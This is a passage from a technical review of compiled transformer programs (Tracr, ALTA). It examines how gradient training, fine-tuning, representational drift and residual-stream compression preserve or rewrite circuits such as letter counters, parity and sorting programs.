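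Abudy and colleagues had to optimise MDL with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones. The algorithm left some networks almost unchanged and compressed others. For example, a network for nested sums shrank from 967 to 635 bits when only its weights could change, with the same test loss. They suggest a smooth approximation of MDL as future work. Without one, these results do not show that MDL would protect a compiled program during gradient descent.

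### Parity programs and small errors

How well a correct program tolerates small changes to its weights depends partly on the function it computes. A function's sensitivity on a given input is the number of single-symbol changes to that input that would alter the function's output. Parity, the function that determines whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the output. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 for strings of any length.

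Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers computing functions like parity occupy isolated points in parameter space. If a wide transformer computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, a random change to its weights, however small, produces an average squared change in its output of at least close to 1 on long enough strings. A transformer that output 0 on every string would have a squared error of 1.

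Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit in a string of n bits typically shifts an average by only about 1/n. To turn that shift into a different answer, the network has to magnify it, which layer normalisation can do by dividing by a very small standard deviation. A slight change in the weights can alter that standard deviation enough to ruin the magnification.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. They measured the sharpness of the solutions, which is how much random weight changes altered their outputs. Sharpness rose with string length for parity but barely changed for three less sensitive functions. In runs on 25-bit strings, the loss dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

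The proof does not directly describe the mechanism of Tracr models, which have no layer normalisation, but the arithmetic of a compiled parity program shows a similar weakness. Suppose the program counts the 1s with a counting head and then looks up whether the count is even. The attention share on the BOS token is 1/21 with 20 ones and 1/22 with 21, a difference of about 0.002, so the lookup table needs a steepness of more than 900 to separate them. Lowering the BOS score by about 0.024, out of 100, moves the share to the threshold where the answer starts to change. With 100 ones, a shift of 0.005 is enough. A program that reports whether most bits are 1 can make the same miscount and still be right, unless the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

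This is a problem for the proposal to add noise to compiled weights before training them. Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness with random changes of typical size 0.02. Changes of that size in the attention scores could break a compiled parity program on strings with a few dozen ones, and training would then have to return the weights to the very small region where the program works.

An isolated solution can still be a resting point, because gradient descent without noise would stay at an exact minimum no matter how sharp it was. Hahn and Rofin state that their theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path of training. The theorem also covers only very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Their argument helps explain why trained transformers tend to learn rules that depend on few inputs at a time. This tendency matters when training revises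 an inserted structure.

Intermediate steps remove much of the difficulty. If a model writes down the parity of each successive prefix, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness for such models even at lengths of around 300. A follow-up, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), identifies the same growth of sensitivity with length beyond parity, in multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another.

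### Movement that leaves the loss unchanged

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. If a network multiplies its input by u and then by w, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same output. A compiled transformer has many more such alternatives. Because it has no layer normalisation, applying any invertible matrix Q to everything written to the residual stream, and its inverse to everything read from it, leaves every output unchanged. In the fraction program, `is_a` might then lie along a diagonal instead of having its own dimension. The algorithm would be the same, but the compiler's labels would no longer match the dimensions.

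The gradient is zero along these directions, so it neither causes nor prevents movement along them, but noise can cause it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) derives how this happens in a linear network trained on one example at a time to reproduce its input. Each example pushes the weights slightly off the set of best solutions. The gradient then pulls them back, but not to exactly the same place. Over many steps, the weights wander randomly along the set.

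In these equations, the pushes are proportional to the strength of the L2 penalty. Without the penalty, a network that fits every example perfectly has zero gradient on each one, so its weights stop moving. The weights of a compiled program with an exact numerical output should also stay fixed when trained with squared error and no weight decay. Cross-entropy or weight decay would leave some gradient on individual examples, which would be a source of noise.

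The wandering can also have a preferred direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, kept training small networks long after their loss had settled. In nearly all of 1,151 simulations, the networks slowly moved towards solutions where the loss was less sensitive to changes in the weights, usually with fewer active units. Without added noise, plain gradient descent produced no such change, but Adam still did. Noise may therefore move a compiled program with narrow thresholds towards an equivalent that tolerates larger weight changes, if there is one nearby.

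*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found a similar separation between behaviour and mechanism in a much larger network. Wilam followed 169 pieces of Python grammar as OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, was trained on two trillion tokens. For each piece, Wilam tracked the 5% of feed-forward neurons that responded most strongly to it, called its carriers.

Behaviour settled early, with the loss at the relevant positions reaching its floor within the first 4% of training for the 16 pieces of grammar where the study could measure this. But the neurons carrying each piece were still changing at the end of training for all 169 pieces. By then, the function had moved to other neurons, and only 14% of the neurons in a typical early set were still carriers. Removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did, while removing the early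 set did not have a clearly different effect from removing random neurons.

Random wandering explains only part of this. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory predicts slower change for common inputs, but Wilam found no such pattern, and the change kept slowing even though the learning rate was constant. The best-supported explanation is that training moves among many equivalent sets of neurons, since 57% of departures from a set were later followed by a return. Wilam could neither confirm nor rule out a contribution from weight decay. The study covers one model and one training run, and the model was still learning other things from its data, so some of the movement may have affected the loss.

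Stable behaviour during drift may also depend on continued training. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation in which the hidden weights of a trained network drifted randomly while its output weights stayed frozen. The network's performance deteriorated, whereas a network in which training kept adjusting all the weights stayed accurate. Freezing the last layer of a compiled model to preserve its meaning could therefore make the model more vulnerable to drift in earlier layers, unless training keeps correcting them.

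### What people can compile and what training finds

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) compares compiled programs with trained transformers on the same tasks. ALTA is a language and compiler similar to RASP and Tracr, but it also allows loops, which it runs by reusing the same layer. Its feed-forward layers implement if-then rules instead of full lookup tables.

One of its parity programs passes a running result from each bit to the next, one bit per layer. It needs only seven rules and works at any length, given enough layers. Another counts all the 1s in one step and looks up whether the total is even. Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers from random weights on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on up to 40. The trained models behaved like the counting program, handling some longer strings but failing when a string had more 1s than any in training. They did so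 even though the counting program needs 31 rules to cover the training data, far more than the step-by-step program. However, the step-by-step program needs many more layers.

A similar gap appeared on SCAN, a set of tasks in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled program solved every example, using up to 512 layers. Transformers trained on the same tasks generalised poorly, and adding layers did not help.

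These models started from random weights, so their failures do not show that training would abandon a compiled solution. ALTA's theorems are more relevant because they concern compiled feed-forward weights, trained to reproduce the program's intermediate values with a penalty on large weights. If fitting the training data requires every rule and every condition in each rule, the compiled weights are a local optimum in the limited sense that slightly changing any single weight makes the objective worse. If the data never use some rule or condition, at least one of its weights affects only the penalty, which pulls that weight towards zero.

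For a letter counter trained on strings with at most four a's, this means that weight decay would shrink the entries for five and six toward zero. A test set that also stops at four a's would not reveal the change. The guarantee does not cover attention weights, changes to several weights at once, or training on final answers alone. But it suggests that training data should exercise every part of a program one wants to keep.

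The majority function, which tests whether more than half the bits are 1, is a simpler example of how a trained transformer can differ from a constructed one. A transformer can compute it by setting all query and key weights to zero, which spreads attention evenly, and then checking whether the average bit exceeds one half. In all ten runs of a small experiment, one-layer transformers trained with Adam on 11-bit strings got every answer right on 301-bit strings, but none learned to spread attention evenly. Each position attended about three times as strongly to bits that matched its own as to bits that differed.

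One explanation is that training can still lower a correct program's loss by widening its margin. For an 11-bit string with six 1s, attention spread evenly over the bits gives an average of 0.545, which is 0.045 above the threshold. The learned pattern gives 0.557, which widens the gap by about a quarter. Both patterns give the correct answer, but with the same output weights the learned one has a lower cross-entropy.

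Noiseless training that starts from the constructed solution would leave the even attention in place, because paired zero matrices receive no gradient. Training from compiled weights can therefore stay at a solution that training from random weights never found, though a little noise in the initial weights could change that.

A transformer may also fail to learn a constructed solution because of how it is trained. dimitrisp's *Can You Train a Computer?* describes how a research group built a transformer by hand that executes SUBLEQ, a computer language with a single instruction, but failed to train one to do the same. A later attempt succeeded on a small version with 32 memory cells, after changes that included a simpler encoding of numbers, a gradual curriculum and a loss that weighted changed memory cells 100 times more heavily. The trained model ran unfamiliar programs, including multiplication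 and square roots, with over 99.5% accuracy. Gradient descent can therefore learn the same function as the hand-built network, though the trained network may compute it by a different mechanism.

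## Fine-tuning that keeps the compiled circuit and adds a small change

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct published evidence on compiled initialisation in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They compiled two programs with Tracr, then fine-tuned the networks by training them further on a related task. They concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves the old circuit in place and adds a wrapper, a small learned change to its output. In their compiled models, this held in some settings, but in others the circuit did not survive.

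### Retraining a letter counter

The first program counts the a's in a string, in slightly more steps than the earlier letter counters. A feed-forward layer marks each letter with 1 if it is an "a" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then selects the positions marked 1, another feed-forward layer turns the head's output into a count, and a last head copies the result. The compiled network has three blocks, each with one attention head. Because of how the program states its selection condition, only the second position in the string attends to the a's, so its row is the relevant one in the attention maps.

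Jain and colleagues then trained this network to count b's in random strings over a nine-letter alphabet. They ran 10,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in batches of 96. They chose this simpler optimiser because Tracr's sparse weights caused sudden spikes in the gradient, especially with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Before training, they also added Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.001), to the weights, too little to reduce accuracy. This is close to the first idea on MadHatter's list of untried ideas.

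They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, and they varied the share of correlated strings in the training data. In a correlated string, the number of b's exceeds the number of a's by a constant q. A model can answer correctly on these strings without ever looking at a "b". With q = 2, the shortcut works like this:

| String | a's | b's (right answer) | "Count a, add 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| abbbcd | 1 | 3 | 3 |
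| bcabbabd | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| bdbc | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| aabcaa | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| cdbe | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first three strings are correlated and the last two are not. A model trained only on strings like the first three could reach perfect accuracy with the shortcut but fail on almost all other strings.

The old circuit computes a function f, and the shortcut computes g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + q. Jain and colleagues call g the wrapper. They call the old ability "weakly relevant" to the new task if some wrapper gives right answers on the fine-tuning data only, and "strongly relevant" if it also gives right answers on every other input from the task. In a counter with a numerical output, a single weight can implement this wrapper by adding q from the constant dimension to the count. The correct revision is much harder to reach because the attention is saturated.

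### What the fine-tuned counters learned

Each entry below gives the percentage of strings on which the fine-tuned model reported the right number of b's, first for correlated test strings and then for uncorrelated ones:

| Learning rate | No correlated training strings | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0.7 |
| 10⁻² | 96.3 / 98.8 | 99.4 / 95.9 | 99.6 / 97.0 | 98.3 / 0.2 |
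| 10⁻³ | 1.2 / 27.2 | 90.9 / 2.3 | 98.3 / 0.7 | 94.3 / 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0 / 28.7 | 65.1 / 5.6 | 84.2 / 2.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 |

When every training string was correlated, the models learned the shortcut at all four learning rates. A modest share of uncorrelated strings was enough to prevent this at learning rates of 10⁻² and above. With 80% correlated strings, the model trained at 10⁻² still learned to count b's, but with 90% its accuracy on uncorrelated strings fell to 39.3%.

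The model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻³ with 50% correlated strings was right on about 91% of correlated strings and 2% of uncorrelated ones, so it failed on more than half of strings like those it was trained on. Counting b's would have solved them all. The model apparently learned the shortcut because training at that learning rate could not find this better solution. Without any correlated strings, the models trained at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ did not learn to count b's, and they no longer reliably reported the number of a's.

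The attention maps fit these accuracies. After training without correlated strings, the models behaved as follows:

- At 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the head still attended to the a's and had not learned to attend to the b's.
- At 10⁻², it attended to the b's as well as the a's.
- At 10⁻¹, training distorted the compiled pattern, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a different way to count.

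After training on correlated strings alone, the head kept attending to the a's even at 10⁻¹. At 10⁻², attention to the b's shrank as the share of correlated strings rose, and almost vanished at 100%. The feed-forward activations still distinguished the a's at 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

These results partly match the expectation, based on the arithmetic on compiled weights, that training would leave the saturated head unchanged and count the new letter elsewhere. The a's kept their attention at 10⁻², but the compiled head also began to attend to the b's, so their exclusion was less permanent than expected from the gradients at the first step. Jain and colleagues do not trace which weights made this possible. The added noise and the large, uneven early steps are both plausible causes.

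The wrapper probably also depended on features of the string other than the number of a's. A model that only counted the a's and added q would never report the count itself, since q is not zero. Yet the model trained at 10⁻¹ on correlated strings alone did so on 35.8% of uncorrelated strings, and the one trained at 10⁻⁴ did so on 10.6%, although both were almost always right on correlated strings.

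### Deleting the wrapper

If a wrapper sits on top of an intact circuit, deleting it should bring the old behaviour back. Jain and colleagues looked for it by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They first computed the loss of the fine-tuned model on the old task, counting a's, and its gradient. Setting a weight w to zero changes that loss by approximately

−w × ∂L/∂w

so the weights with the largest product w × ∂L/∂w are the ones whose removal should help the old task most. They deleted the top-ranked weights in a single step, with no retraining.

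After fine-tuning on correlated strings, deleting one weight raised the accuracy of counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Deleting a weight cannot build a counter, so most of the a-counting circuit must have survived fine-tuning. No such jump appeared in models fine-tuned without correlated strings, and wrappers confined to a few weights appeared only at the learning rates 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

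However, the ranking can pick the wrong weight. Suppose a model outputs v × (number of a's) + w, with v = 1 and w = 2, and the loss is half the squared error. On a string with three a's, the model outputs 5 instead of 3, so the loss is 2. The product is 4 for w, the wrapper, and 6 for v, which multiplies the count, so the ranking picks v. Pruning v would lower the loss to 0.5, but the model would then output 2 for every string.

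Jain and colleagues checked for this kind of false recovery by looking at the distribution of the pruned model's answers. The model still gave many different counts, so it had not gained accuracy by repeating a common one.

### Training the model back

In their second test, reverse fine-tuning, they trained the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measured how quickly the old ability returned. A few small updates should be enough if the circuit is intact under a wrapper, but if it is gone, the model should need about as long as one that never had it. The control was therefore a model that started out counting b's and had never counted a's. This is more sensible than using a randomly initialised network, because counting any letter requires much of the same machinery, so almost any model that could already count would learn faster than a random one.

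The fine-tuned Tracr model relearned to count a's in far fewer steps than the control, and it did so even at very small learning rates, whereas the control succeeded only at the larger rate of 10⁻². In the attention maps, the original pattern returned when the model was fine-tuned at 10⁻² and then reverse fine-tuned at 10⁻⁴, but not when it was fine-tuned at 10⁻¹ and then reverse fine-tuned at 10⁻³.

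The detailed accuracies are less tidy, and the published table seems to contain a labelling error. As printed, it has one model reporting the right number of a's on 96.5% of correlated strings and the right number of b's on 100% of the same strings. That is impossible, because the two numbers differ in every correlated string. Swapping the two middle column headings makes every row possible. On that reading, these are the percentages of uncorrelated strings on which models fine-tuned at 10⁻² counted the a's correctly after reverse fine-tuning:

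| Rate for training back | 0% correlated | 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 10⁻³ | 99.9 | 17.1 | 87.6 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 75.2 | 99.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 99.6 |

The first row is weak evidence about whether the a-counter survived, because a learning rate of 10⁻² is high enough to teach the network a new letter from scratch. At 10⁻⁴, recovery was almost complete for the models trained on purely correlated or purely uncorrelated strings, but it failed for three of the mixtures in between. Recovery was also much weaker on the correlated test strings, where the models trained back at 10⁻³ were right between 2% and 69% of the time. A fully restored a-counter would do well on both kinds of string.

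Fast recovery is therefore good evidence that something useful survived, but weaker evidence that the whole program did. A model might relearn quickly because one important part remained, or because its weights were close to another solution. Slow recovery is also ambiguous. If the wrapper has pushed some unit into a region with no gradient, an intact circuit can be hard to reach with small updates.

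### The program that learning rates of 10⁻³ and above disrupted

The second compiled program finds the fifth-largest letter in a string without repeats, where "a" is the largest. In the first block, each position attends to the letters that come before its own in the alphabet, and the network counts them to get a rank. A later feed-forward layer identifies the letter with exactly four others ranked ahead of it, and a head in the third block copies that letter to the output. For "bdafhmxpqn", the answer is "h".

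Fine-tuning asked for a different rank, and in correlated strings the new answer was always a fixed number of letters further along the alphabet than the old one. So the available shortcut was to find the old letter and shift it. The percentages are for the new task:

| Learning rate | Sorting step in first block | Trained without correlation: uncorrelated / correlated test | Trained on correlated strings only: uncorrelated test |
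|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | Distorted | 99.3 / 34.5 | 37.8 |
| 10⁻² | Distorted | 52.6 / 0.2 | 14.4 |
| 10⁻³ | Distorted | 28.5 / 20.2 | 14.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Kept | 91.1 / 82.6 | 88.6 |

The sorting step stayed intact only at the smallest learning rate, where the model changed which letter it read out but not the ranking. Jain and colleagues attribute the poor results at the other rates to damage to the sorting step. This explanation fits the rows for 10⁻² and 10⁻³.

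It doesn't fit the row for 10⁻¹, where the model reached 99.3% on uncorrelated strings despite the distortion. That model had presumably found another way to compute the answer, which would make this a case of replacement. The new method seems to have been narrower than the original program, since the model was right on only 34.5% of correlated strings, a kind it had not seen in training. The model that kept the sorting step was right on 82.6% of them.

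In the last column, a model trained at 10⁻⁴ only on correlated strings still got 88.6% of uncorrelated ones right, so it had mostly ignored the shortcut. This is probably because the program computes every letter's rank whether or not it needs it. Selecting another rank requires changing one comparison, which gradients can reach, whereas the letter counter discards the b's before it counts. The same kind of misleading data therefore led to a proper revision of this program but a wrapper around the letter counter.

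### Results that belong to other models

Most of the main text of Jain and colleagues' paper concerns networks with no compiled weights, though readers often quote these results as if they applied to the whole paper. Jain and colleagues trained transformers with about three million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting a's, b's or c's, then fine-tuned them to count only b's. This is evidence about compiled circuits by analogy, because the starting circuit came from training and there was no source program to compare it with.

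| | Compiled counter | Models trained on grammars |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mechanism | Known program | Learned and not fully known |
| Pruning that restored the old task | One weight | 5–15 neurons, at a small learning rate |
| Linear probes | None reported | The number of a's usually stayed readable |
| Reverse fine-tuning | Faster than the control, but uneven | About 100–3,000 steps, against 4,500 for the control |

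A neuron here is a whole row of a weight matrix, so 5–15 neurons contain many more weights than the single one in the Tracr model. The linear probes predicted the number of a's from the residual stream after each block. They lost accuracy mainly when the learning rate was the higher of two settings and the model had rarely been trained to count b's before fine-tuning.

Jain and colleagues also used the grammar models for a harder test of whether fine-tuning can remove an ability. They trained the models to answer with the number of b's whenever they were prompted for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning still restored the old answers about as fast as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. In another experiment, any of several tokens could specify the same counting task. Fine-tuning with one token suppressed counting a's for inputs with that token, but if counting b's had been common enough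 in the model's earlier training, it still counted a's perfectly when the input used another token for the task.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it in several ways to stop it writing plot twists. After the harshest method, 12% of its stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model trained without any. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised this to 56%, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are close to sixteenths, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. For the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

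### How far the claim extends

Jain and colleagues conclude that, in general, fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", but they limit this claim to learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below that of the original training. This limit has no clear meaning for a compiled model, which had no original training. They based the labels "small" and "large" on what is usual for the optimiser, but the boundary differs between the two programs. A rate of 10⁻³ left the counter's attention pattern intact but distorted the sorting step.

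The choice of tasks also makes reuse more likely. Each new task differs from the old one in a single letter or rank, and the correlated strings were built so that adding a constant to the old answer gives the right one. Keeping the program would not help on an unrelated task, though damaging it might not help either.

A larger model could be either more or less likely to keep the compiled circuit. With one head per block, a Tracr model has little spare capacity, so a new computation has to overwrite the old one or build on it. A large model has room for a wrapper, but also for learning a complete second mechanism and no longer using the first.

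The training runs were also short, with no weight decay reported, so a selector that survived them might not survive a longer run with decay. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so some of the irregular entries may be due to chance.

The compiled results support a narrower claim than the paper's headline. Training tends to keep the old program and add a simple change to it when that change is enough to produce the new answers and the updates are small for that program.

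### Circuits that move in large language models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned all the weights of two language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and repeatedly extracted the circuit for a task during training. The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the model could already do. This evidence applies to compiled circuits only by analogy, because these models learned their circuits from text.

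Their circuits are graphs in which each node is a whole weight matrix, such as the query matrix of an attention layer. For every connection between two nodes, they replaced the signal along it with the signal from a different input and measured how much the output logits changed. Call this effect I. The circuit distance between two checkpoints is the sum over all connections of the change in that effect:

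distance = Σ |I(before) − I(after)|

They scale the result so that tasks with larger logits do not automatically get larger distances.

A second measure, circuit stability, is computed at a single checkpoint. Chen and colleagues extracted the circuit twice, each time from a random fifth of the task's data, ranked the connections by their effect, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value near 1 means that both samples gave nearly the same circuit. They interpret high distance with high stability as a sign that the mechanism has moved to other components, and low distance with low stability as a sign that it is still changing within the same components.

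In Mistral-7B, the distances looked like this (in units of 10⁻⁵):

| Task | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy (points) | Attention distance | Feed-forward distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a pronoun to a name | 100% | −2.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 100% | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Working out what a sentence refers to | 100% | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Boolean logic | Below 40% | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
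| Arithmetic | Below 40% | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Grammatical agreement | Below 40% | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

For the first three tasks, Chen and colleagues kept only 500 examples that the model already answered correctly. The circuits still changed, though less than those for the tasks the model had to learn. Attention usually changed more than the feed-forward layers, though not on the pronoun task. In most of these runs the model also trained on general science questions, but the circuit for another task changed even when the model trained on that task alone.

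Circuit distance can be large even when a model still runs its old program exactly as before. Suppose training doubles all of the model's logits and changes nothing else. Every connection's effect doubles, which can make the distance large, but the ranking of the connections stays the same, so stability stays high. Under the interpretation above, this would wrongly count as a mechanism that had moved to new components. The example is realistic because cross-entropy training tends to increase logits.

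A wrapper would also raise the distance. If a new weight shifts the counter's answer by q, the connections through that weight gain an effect, while the a-counting steps beneath them remain. Some of the measured change could also be noise from extracting the circuits. For arithmetic, the stability of the attention circuit was only 0.45, so even two samples from the same checkpoint gave fairly different rankings.

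Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from asking different questions. Jain and colleagues asked whether the parts of the old ability were still in the network, even if unused, while Chen and colleagues asked which connections the output for a task depended on at each moment. If a model stopped using a circuit without erasing it, the circuit would count as preserved in the first study and changed in the second.

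Some disagreement remains about tasks a model has already mastered. If fine-tuning only added wrappers, further training on such a task should barely change its circuit, but the distances in Mistral-7B suggest that the circuit changes more than that. Jain and colleagues did not run the matching experiment of training a compiled a-counter further on counting a's. In such a run, growing logits, weight decay and drift among equivalent solutions could all change the circuit. The large models' accuracy also fell by 3 to 7 points, so they are not pure examples of a mechanism changing while behaviour stays constant.

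The practical argument of Chen and colleagues is better supported. Some methods find a task's circuit before fine-tuning and then train only that part of the model. For erasing the skill of completing repeated patterns, training the located components scored 0.955 and training an equal number of random ones scored 0.952. The gap was larger for erasing biological knowledge, which depends more on feed-forward layers, at 0.736 against 0.716. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain that a model that has never done a task has no circuit for it yet, so a search before training can point to the wrong neurons. They instead fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data and extrapolate from the direction in which the weights move. Knowing where the program sits in a compiled model therefore does not tell a researcher where training will put a new ability.

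In other work on language models, the conclusion also depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that a model's activations before and after fine-tuning pointed in almost the same directions. But when Chopra decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features, the active features differed considerably. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies whose results are closer to the wrapper account. In one, fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects in a text. In another, training on human preferences bypassed an old ability without removing it.

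Researchers could calibrate these measures on the fine-tuned Tracr counters. They would compute the circuit distance for a counter with a known wrapper and for one that training at a learning rate of 10⁻¹ had rewritten. If the two distances were similar, a large distance in Mistral-7B would be little evidence of whether the old mechanism had survived.

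## Compressing a compiled program into fewer dimensions

The fine-tuned counters kept the compiler's wide residual stream. Other researchers have removed most of that width to test whether a program still works when its variables have to share dimensions. Their evidence bears on compiled initialisation only by analogy, because they froze the compiled layers in some experiments and trained every weight from random values in the others.

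### A matrix between the stream and the layers

Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models with a single learned matrix W. It has D rows and d columns, where D is the width of the compiled stream and d is the smaller width. Each row gives one of the old dimensions a direction in the narrow stream. Every component multiplies by the transpose Wᵀ when it reads from the stream and by W when it writes to it, so the usual update x + f(x · W_in) · W_out becomes

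r + f(r · Wᵀ · W_in) · W_out · W

where r is the narrow stream. The compiler's own weights stay frozen, and all layers share the same W.

A value that one layer writes therefore reaches a later layer multiplied by W · Wᵀ, a D × D matrix that gives how much of each original dimension is recovered and how much leaks into the others. Suppose W stores `is_x` as (1, 0) and a position code as (0.6, 0.8). Writing a 1 to `is_x` then returns 1 on `is_x`, but also 0.6 on the position code. A feature stored as (0, 0) is lost, because reading it always returns 0.

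Training minimises the average over inputs of two terms with equal weight:

loss = L_out + Σ (h_i − ĥ_i)²

L_out compares the final outputs of the compressed and original models, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The sum over layers compares each layer's output in the original model, h_i, with its output in the compressed one, ĥ_i. Lindner and colleagues trained in batches of 256, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of the run. Other weightings of the two terms gave similar results.

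### What the programs gave up

The first program compressed computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Its compiled residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input embeddings and two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The compressed model worked about as well as the original down to a width of six, and its error rose at smaller widths.

At a width of eight, Lindner and colleagues could see what had happened to each feature:

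| Feature | Role in the program | After compression to eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "x", `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | Carry the computation | Mostly separate directions, but `is_x` partly overlaps with the embedding of "x" |
| Embeddings of "a", "b" and "c" | None | Dropped |
| Position codes | Select the earlier positions | Share overlapping directions |

The position codes are an example of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. They can overlap fairly safely because only one is active at any position. By contrast, `is_x` and the embedding of "x" overlap because they carry the same information. For comparison, principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not isolate the features the program needs.

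The second was the sorting program, whose compressed version apparently stored each target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code. That number, t, is enough to find the position, because if each position j gets the score t·j − j²/2, the highest score is at j = t. For t = 2, positions 1, 2 and 3 score 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Lindner and colleagues do not report whether the compressed model used scores like these.

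Only the matrix changed in these experiments, while the layers' weights stayed frozen. The results show that a program can fit into fewer dimensions and which features it can lose, but they don't show that gradient descent would compress a program if it could change all the weights. A compiled model trained in the usual way keeps all D dimensions, so its variables don't have to share them. Gradient descent could also rewrite the layers.

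### A floor under the compression

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, repeated the experiment with programs that reverse and sort a sequence. They added a ReLU after the matrix so that it could cut off small leaks between features at zero. They also compared the compiled models with transformers of the same architecture they trained from scratch.

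To measure superposition without relying on the compiler's labels, they used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. By this measure, a layer with N dimensions is in superposition when F is greater than N.

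The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, but it settled at about 12 effective features, as did the network trained from scratch. For sorting, both models settled at about 10. Narrowing the residual stream towards those numbers did little harm. Narrowing it below them made the models lose features rather than pack more into each dimension, and their performance declined and then collapsed.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks allow little superposition because most of their features are active on most inputs, so overlapping features would constantly interfere. Much of the apparent compression in a Tracr model may therefore be the removal of dimensions the program never needed. This is in some tension with the overlapping position codes in the fraction program, but the two studies used different programs and measures. The fraction program study looked at the directions of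 named features, while Bereska and colleagues weighted unnamed features by how much they were used. They also describe this part of their work as exploratory, and the size of F depends on how one trains the autoencoder.

The match between compiled and trained networks does not show that they work the same way, because two networks can each use 12 effective features and still reverse a sequence by different methods.

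### Compressing thousands of random programs

Baker's master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023), applied the same kind of compression to many randomly generated programs, halving the width of each stream. With only the layer-matching term in the loss, the compressed models matched 70.5% of the originals' outputs on average, and some matched none. Adding the output term raised the average to 97.8% and made the results far more consistent.

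This happens because the layer-matching term compares what each layer computes before W compresses the result into the residual stream. No later layer reads the program's final answer, so W could discard that answer without raising the loss. Baker saw this in one model, where the dimensions holding the output disappeared under the first loss and came back under the second.

Another of Baker's tests is relevant to adding noise to compiled weights before training. Baker took the sorting program, left the stream at full width and started W as the identity matrix plus noise, very close to a correct solution. Training moved W towards the identity but left some of the noise in place. W could have ended as any rotation without harm, since only W · Wᵀ affects the outputs, but Baker found noise in W · Wᵀ too.

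Baker's explanation is that compiled inputs are mostly zeros, so each training step gives a gradient to only a small part of the matrix. Replacing the token embeddings with random vectors let W reach the identity, but average accuracy fell to 61.1%. Noise in a compiled model may similarly persist in weights that the training data rarely activate, which would make it hard to tell leftover noise from learned change.

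Baker also showed that W can be multiplied into the neighbouring weights once, as Wᵀ · W_in and W_out · W, to give an ordinary narrow transformer with the same outputs. Such a network would be an interesting starting point for free training because it has a known program and little spare width, but Baker did not use one in this way.

### Training every weight to match the program

The thesis also trained a third set of networks, which Baker called natural models. These kept the compressed architecture, but all their weights started at random values and were trained. Each layer was still trained to match the corresponding layer of a compiled model. Baker's natural models are two years older than the 2025 work that Vergara-Browne and Soto describe as, to their knowledge, the first to distil models compiled with Tracr.

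The purpose of all these networks was to train a decompiler, a model that takes in a transformer's weights and predicts the RASP program behind them:

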